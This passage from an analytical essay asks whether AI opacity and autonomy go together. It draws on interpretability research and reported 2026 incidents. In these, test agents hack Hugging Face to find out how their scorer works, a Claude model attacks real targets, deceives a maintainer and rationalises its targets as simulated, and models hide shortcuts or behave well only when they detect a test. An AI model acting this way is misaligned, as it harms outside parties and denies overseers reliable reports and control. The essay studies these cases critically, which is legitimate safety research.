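Cammarata thinks most apparent jumbles have a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that these were "pr" words too. He calls the appearance of a jumble "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron" in the passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*.

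In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is apparently one of the two directions in which a neuron can respond, such as to pointed shapes in one direction and rounded shapes in the other. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. If every neuron has two poles and they are independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job in each direction.

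The essay also revisits GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they aren't directly comparable. The 90% comes from a different model, and since 2023 the tools have improved and the idea of what counts as one meaning has changed.

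That last point is the main criticism. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of the examples still look like jumbles to him. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is much more enthusiastic, unintentionally shows the danger with a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. It suggests that the neuron detects things manufactured in Italy. A clever person can find a link between almost any five things, so the link should be tested by whether it predicts what the neuron will respond to next. The V shape does well on this test, since it covers flames and pool tables, which have nothing to do with cats or cars. The public account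 of the language-model audit does not yet show that its labels do as well.

Nanda also worries that correctly labeling every neuron would not be enough to understand what a network is doing. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata anticipates this objection, arguing that each explanation constrains the others, so understanding should get easier as more neurons are explained. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come. If he is right, networks have seemed opaque partly because of how people studied them.

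### The argument from legible plans

The Sokoban program is the clearest of these cases, and it supports an argument against the opacity thesis:

1. The program guides its moves by plans.
2. Nobody wrote those plans, or the method of making them, into the program.
3. Researchers can read the plans, and can predict what the program will do if they alter them.
4. So a machine can guide itself by plans that did not come from its makers and that people understand.

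The interventions support the first and third premises, and the way the program learned supports the second. Its designers chose the network's layout and rewarded it for solving puzzles, but did not choose bidirectional search. Arthur Samuel, by contrast, picked the factors that his checkers program weighed. Researchers had to discover the bidirectional search years after other people had designed this kind of network.

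This is a serious problem for the argument from Lovelace, which assumes that if designers can explain how a machine produced something, the product originated with the designers. Bush and colleagues can explain the program's routes in some detail, but neither they nor the designers chose those routes. The finding also counts against the constitutive reading of the opacity thesis, because probes only read the program's activations and can't have stopped it from guiding itself.

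A plan can belong to a machine even if other people can rewrite it. Drugs and brain stimulation can alter people's plans too, and nobody concludes that those people never had any. Reading a plan is also different from rewriting it, as it was for the neuroscientists who could predict Jill's vote. Bush and colleagues were partly responsible for the long route they forced the program to take, but not for the short route it took when they left it alone.

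The results also count against the evidential reading, at least for planning. While the program was opaque, nobody could tell whether it was planning or following rules of thumb. Its opacity wasn't evidence for either, because a large set of rules of thumb would have been just as hard to read. Researchers became confident that it was planning only when they could explain what it was doing.

A defender of the thesis can still say that planning isn't goal autonomy. The Sokoban program's goal, if it has one, is to solve puzzles, because its trainers rewarded it for solving them. Claude rhymed because someone had asked for a rhyming couplet. The model that exploited reward models' quirks came closer to having an aim of its own, since it exploited some quirks that nobody had rewarded it for exploiting. But researchers had told it about those quirks and trained it to exploit similar ones, so they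 had more or less intended its aim. These cases show that people can understand how a machine chooses the means to a goal. None of them involves a machine that chose its own goals, so whether people could understand one remains open.

### Three replies

The findings are also partial. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured a small fraction of the model's computation and did not explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. A defender of the view that autonomy requires incomprehensibility could claim that whatever makes a system autonomous lies in the part nobody has interpreted. These studies neither rule that out nor support it, but the parts researchers have interpreted include planning, one of the more plausible places to look for autonomy. More importantly, nobody has yet fully understood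 a capable language model, so the claim that a completely understood machine would be a mere instrument is untested.

Another reply is that researchers find human-looking concepts because those are what they look for. Bush and colleagues decided beforehand which two questions to ask about each square. The program might also use concepts that would never occur to a Sokoban player. Splitting activity into features is supposed to avoid this problem, but people still write the labels, and the number of features depends on settings the researchers choose. One setting may give a single feature where another gives several narrower ones. *Methodological disaster zone* also mentions a benchmark on which even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders.

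Williams and colleagues think researchers can divide up a network in different ways for different purposes, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real division of an animal. On this view, researchers should judge each division by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the system does. The Sokoban probes do well by that standard. The researchers chose the question, but the program's activity could have failed to contain an answer. The reply is better as a warning about what they may have missed. Schut and colleagues accept that warning, and complain that interpretability has mostly tried to force machine knowledge into existing human knowledge.

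The hardest question is whether any of these features counts as a plan, a belief or a goal. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the pattern of activity, from its content, what the pattern is about. Following Chalmers, they also distinguish representing something from believing or intending it. The feature for reward models' quirks might be part of a goal of scoring well with them, or it might be closer to a belief about what good answers look like, which the model applies whenever it writes one. The model would add the extra verse in either case.

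In 2023, researchers trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true, and two of them described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes often failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that would make sense if the belief were true. Other researchers responded with better data and with interventions. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for beliefs in language models, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

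The Sokoban routes do well by the standard of use, because altering them changes the moves as a changed plan should. The "rabbit" features do fairly well too. The case for a goal is weaker, since someone with a goal usually also looks for new ways to achieve it when the old ones fail. Researchers could test this in the model with the hidden aim by telling it that reward models no longer score extra verses highly. If its goal is to score well with them, it should drop the verses and try something else. If it keeps adding them, it is probably following a habit, and the feature would need a name that implies less.

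## Whether opacity and autonomy rise together in today's systems

Researchers can learn something about one model's aims by telling it that its old methods no longer work, but they have to compare different systems to find out whether opacity and autonomy rise together. In the table below, a system pursues an aim if changing the effects of its actions would change what it does, which is how Kenton and colleagues define an agent.

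| | Pursues no aim | Pursues an aim |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow how it works** | A pocket calculator | A route planner that a programmer wrote by hand |
| **People can't follow how it works** | A large image classifier | A language model working as an agent |

An image classifier labels a photograph "cat" regardless of whether the label leads someone to feed the cat or lock it out, and its developers can't trace how its weights produce the label. A symbolic route planner finds another way when a bridge closes, and its programmer can point to the lines of code responsible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes such symbolic programs as generally transparent.

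Every cell has an example, so neither property guarantees the other. The two properties would still be correlated if calculators and language-model agents greatly outnumbered classifiers and route planners. Nobody has counted the systems in each cell, and the result would depend on whether a million copies of one classifier count as one system or a million.

If opacity and autonomy are correlated in today's systems, large-scale training probably explains much of the correlation. Training makes a system opaque because people may not know which parts of the finished program come from their own instructions and which the system learned from data. Training also gives language models the general ability to work alone for hours.

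Suppose a survey covers 100 systems that came from large-scale training and 100 that programmers wrote by hand. Of the trained systems, 80 are opaque, and 30% work as agents whether they are opaque or not. Of the hand-written ones, 10 are opaque, and 10% of both the opaque and the legible ones work as agents. Altogether, 25 of the 90 opaque systems are agents (28%), compared with 15 of the 110 legible ones (14%). Opaque systems are about twice as likely to be agents in this survey because trained systems are more often opaque and more often agents. Once we know how a system was made, learning whether it is opaque doesn't change the chance that it is an agent.

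People who wonder whether a new language model is autonomous already know that it came from large-scale training, so the evidential reading is useful to them only if the more autonomous trained models are also more opaque. Several incidents in 2026, in which agents left their test environments and got into real systems, are useful for checking this because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do and investigators then tried to find out why.

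### What OpenAI's agents wanted

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to reconstruct the agents' reasons. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate.

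Their explanation depends on a mistake the agents made. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way (its creators estimate 30–40%), and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for how they got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

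Wijk and colleagues had AI systems list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
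| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents that attacked seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or earlier attempts, although the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something.

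This is an ordinary explanation in terms of reasons. The agents wanted to pass, and what they did makes sense only given their false belief about how OpenAI would mark them. They also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was out of scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third, which had probably joined in the hacking, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because that would be social engineering, and the plan's author obeyed.

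The agents' aims were mostly not their own, since the goal of passing came from the test. Helping other agents is a better candidate for goal autonomy. To get results that might help the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and OpenAI had not instructed them to do this. But one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If their helpfulness came from that training, the agents extended a trained habit to a situation nobody had planned for. Either way, people could easily understand the aim.

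The motives are less certain than the table suggests. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the counts closely and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Nearly all the other attackers were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so nobody could run it again with one belief changed to see whether it still attacked. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the team far too small and its remit far too narrow.

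In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Wijk and colleagues heard some evidence for this from several researchers, who said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Agents are also well known to cheat when given impossible tasks. OpenAI could therefore probably have foreseen this kind of trouble, though not which company the agents would attack or when. If the court agrees, there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The agents would have been no less independent, since OpenAI could have expected trouble without planning it.

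### Claude's stated reasons

Anthropic found its own cases harder to explain. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

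In July, Anthropic knew of three incidents in which models had attacked real targets. The models had written that they were in a simulation, so it seemed to Anthropic that they had attacked because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

The most worrying case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, and had described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72% of them.

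The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. If it had been acting on the belief that the target was simulated, doubting that belief should have made it more cautious. The model may still have thought a simulation more likely, and it did abandon its original plan every time a line of text stated outright that the target was on the public internet. But going ahead despite signs that the target may be real isn't relying on a belief that it is simulated.

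Another experiment suggests a different explanation. The researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of its own work were enough to make Mythos 5 ignore the reminder more often than not. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence, so the model may have continued largely because it had already started.

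Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, also attacked a real company, but its explanation fit its behaviour better. It recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so its stated reason seems to have been at least part of its real one.

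Mythos 5 behaves in ways that are harder to explain than Opus 4.7's conduct, but it is not more autonomous, as the evidential reading would lead us to expect. Anthropic found no sign that either model had goals beyond its assigned task, so the two do not differ in goal autonomy. Mythos 5 shows less rational autonomy. An agent that governs itself by reasons should stop when its reason turns out to be doubtful, but Mythos 5 mostly found another way to keep its conclusion. Its conduct is puzzling because the reasons it gave differ from whatever actually moved it, and that gap counts against rational autonomy.

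Researchers know fairly well what the model was trying to do in this case, but much less about why it was willing to do it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training. Its researchers also examined the model's activations with tools that describe them in words, and found weak signs that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and the researchers trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more, mainly because they have more experience with them. Those answers also changed with how the question was presented. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

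### The British replay

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people (quoted on Willison's blog).

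To settle this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built simulated versions of the incident, which they reported on in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

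The model often justified itself by concluding, from invalid arguments, that the people were simulated. It never made the opposite error of arguing that a simulated target was real, as a merely confused model probably sometimes would.

The AISI results are not quite consistent with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's replays, a plain statement that the target was real always stopped Mythos 5 from carrying out its original plan. But the attacks were different, and Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model saw, while AISI put it in a summary of earlier work. If momentum matters as much as Anthropic thinks, a fact may have less effect in a summary than in the latest output. Nobody seems to have tested this.

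Another weakness of replays is that a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that the people in the replays were simulated, even if it had no good reason to. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because a model that invents justifications could do so anywhere.

Other models from several companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. When Anthropic replayed the test from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0–13% of the time, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have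 been trained better, or they may have noticed more often that they were in a test. The replay results fit both explanations, which imply very different behaviour in the real world.

### Less to read

Investigators relied heavily on chains of thought in all these cases, and that evidence is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves more of its reasoning unwritten, and the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. In June 2026, Horvitz and West warned that human understanding of AI was declining.

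The chains of thought from the Hugging Face attack were already hard to read. The agents wrote in clipped fragments full of private abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell what part of a passage meant. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* thinks such reasoning is becoming less legible but that people can still follow it reasonably well. Another worries more about scale, because someone who oversees hundreds of agents will see only summaries written by other AI systems, and no single transcript may show that the agents are working together. The agents' collective behavior could then be incomprehensible in practice even if every sentence they wrote was readable.

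Models are also working alone for longer, but this is weak support for the correlational reading, because any two things that increase over the same few years will be correlated. A better test would compare models of about the same age and ability to see whether those that leave more reasoning unwritten also act more independently. The incidents allow only a rough version of that test, and the comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 does not support the thesis.

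Interpretability researchers have also become less ambitious. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained in 2025 why his team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models almost completely. One reason was something that had happened at Anthropic. A model called Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in tests of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, because it had realised that they were tests. Researchers took its activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and subtracted its activations for prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". They then removed the difference from the model's activity:

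v = activations(test) − activations(real user)

new activations = old activations − v

The model apparently stopped treating its situation as a test, so the researchers could resume testing it. Years of work towards a complete explanation had contributed almost nothing to this result.

His team's own experience was another reason. In early 2024 it tried to make sparse autoencoders reproduce models' activity more accurately, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this. The team learned more from trying them on specific tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods such as probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. Nanda now recommends choosing tasks that researchers can test on current models and checking after about two weeks whether an idea has helped.

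Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely in December 2026. In an update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such problems affect models that people already use, and a complete account of how a network works would come too late to help.

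Neither team showed that complete understanding is impossible. They decided that pursuing it was a poor use of their time, much as a doctor treats an infection without tracking every molecule in the patient. But their decision makes the constitutive reading harder to test, because fewer researchers are now trying to understand a capable machine completely.

### Opacity from a misplaced penalty

Training can make a model harder to understand without making it more independent. In an October 2026 account of how it developed Gemini 4 Argon, Google described a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

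For example, suppose that a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and mentioning the shortcut loses 5. A model that takes the shortcut and mentions it gets 5, less than the average for honest work, while one that doesn't mention it gets 10. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so the model learns to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Training can remove a sentence from a model's reasoning without the model deciding to hide anything, so concealment alone doesn't show autonomy. Some models may conceal what they are doing because they have their own purposes and know that others would object. But in Google's run, the model took shortcuts to earn the points Google awarded both before and after the penalty, and the only known change was that people could read less about how it earned them.

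The OpenAI agents worked together for days on projects that nobody had assigned, and they wrote down much of what they were thinking. The model in Google's run acted less independently but became harder to read. At least 20% of the OpenAI agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues had showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but they didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them. The two models came from different companies and had different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model's legibility may depend a great deal on what its developers penalise.

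Developers might also be able to make models more legible. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, who thinks people can still follow agents' reasoning, argues that reasoning becomes less legible when training rewards a model for finishing a task but penalises the cheating its reasoning reveals. A separate training phase that rewarded only clear reasoning would avoid that conflict. If it worked, people would understand the model better, and there is no obvious reason the model would become less able to work alone or choose its own aims.

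### Proofs that machines found

Independence and opacity can also be compared in mathematics. People may not understand a machine's proof, or they may understand it and still not know how the machine found it.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could avoid exponential growth, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found refutation with a computer-checkable proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic also published a refutation and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

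The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, took more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, directed Claude's approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof he released in November 2026 had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 97 years. A version with 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and would take just over five months to read at the same pace.

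A model found the algorithm by itself, for a problem whose solution people simplified within days, while the proof that a mathematician helped steer was too long for anyone to read. Two cases involving very different problems can't establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if a machine's most independent work were the hardest to understand.

The short version of the Riemann proof also shows how quickly this kind of opacity can change. The first version was too long for any human reader to understand, and that had little to do with how independently Claude had worked. Making the proof more than 200 times shorter did not change Claude's part in finding it.

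A student could master one of the simpler 3-SAT proofs without knowing what happened inside the network that first solved the problem. People often can't explain their own discoveries either. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that one of his best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he wasn't thinking about mathematics. Other mathematicians could follow the idea once he had written it down, and nobody thought it was any less his. If researchers one day traced how Claude found its algorithm, they would know much more about Claude, but the algorithm would still be one that no person had given it.
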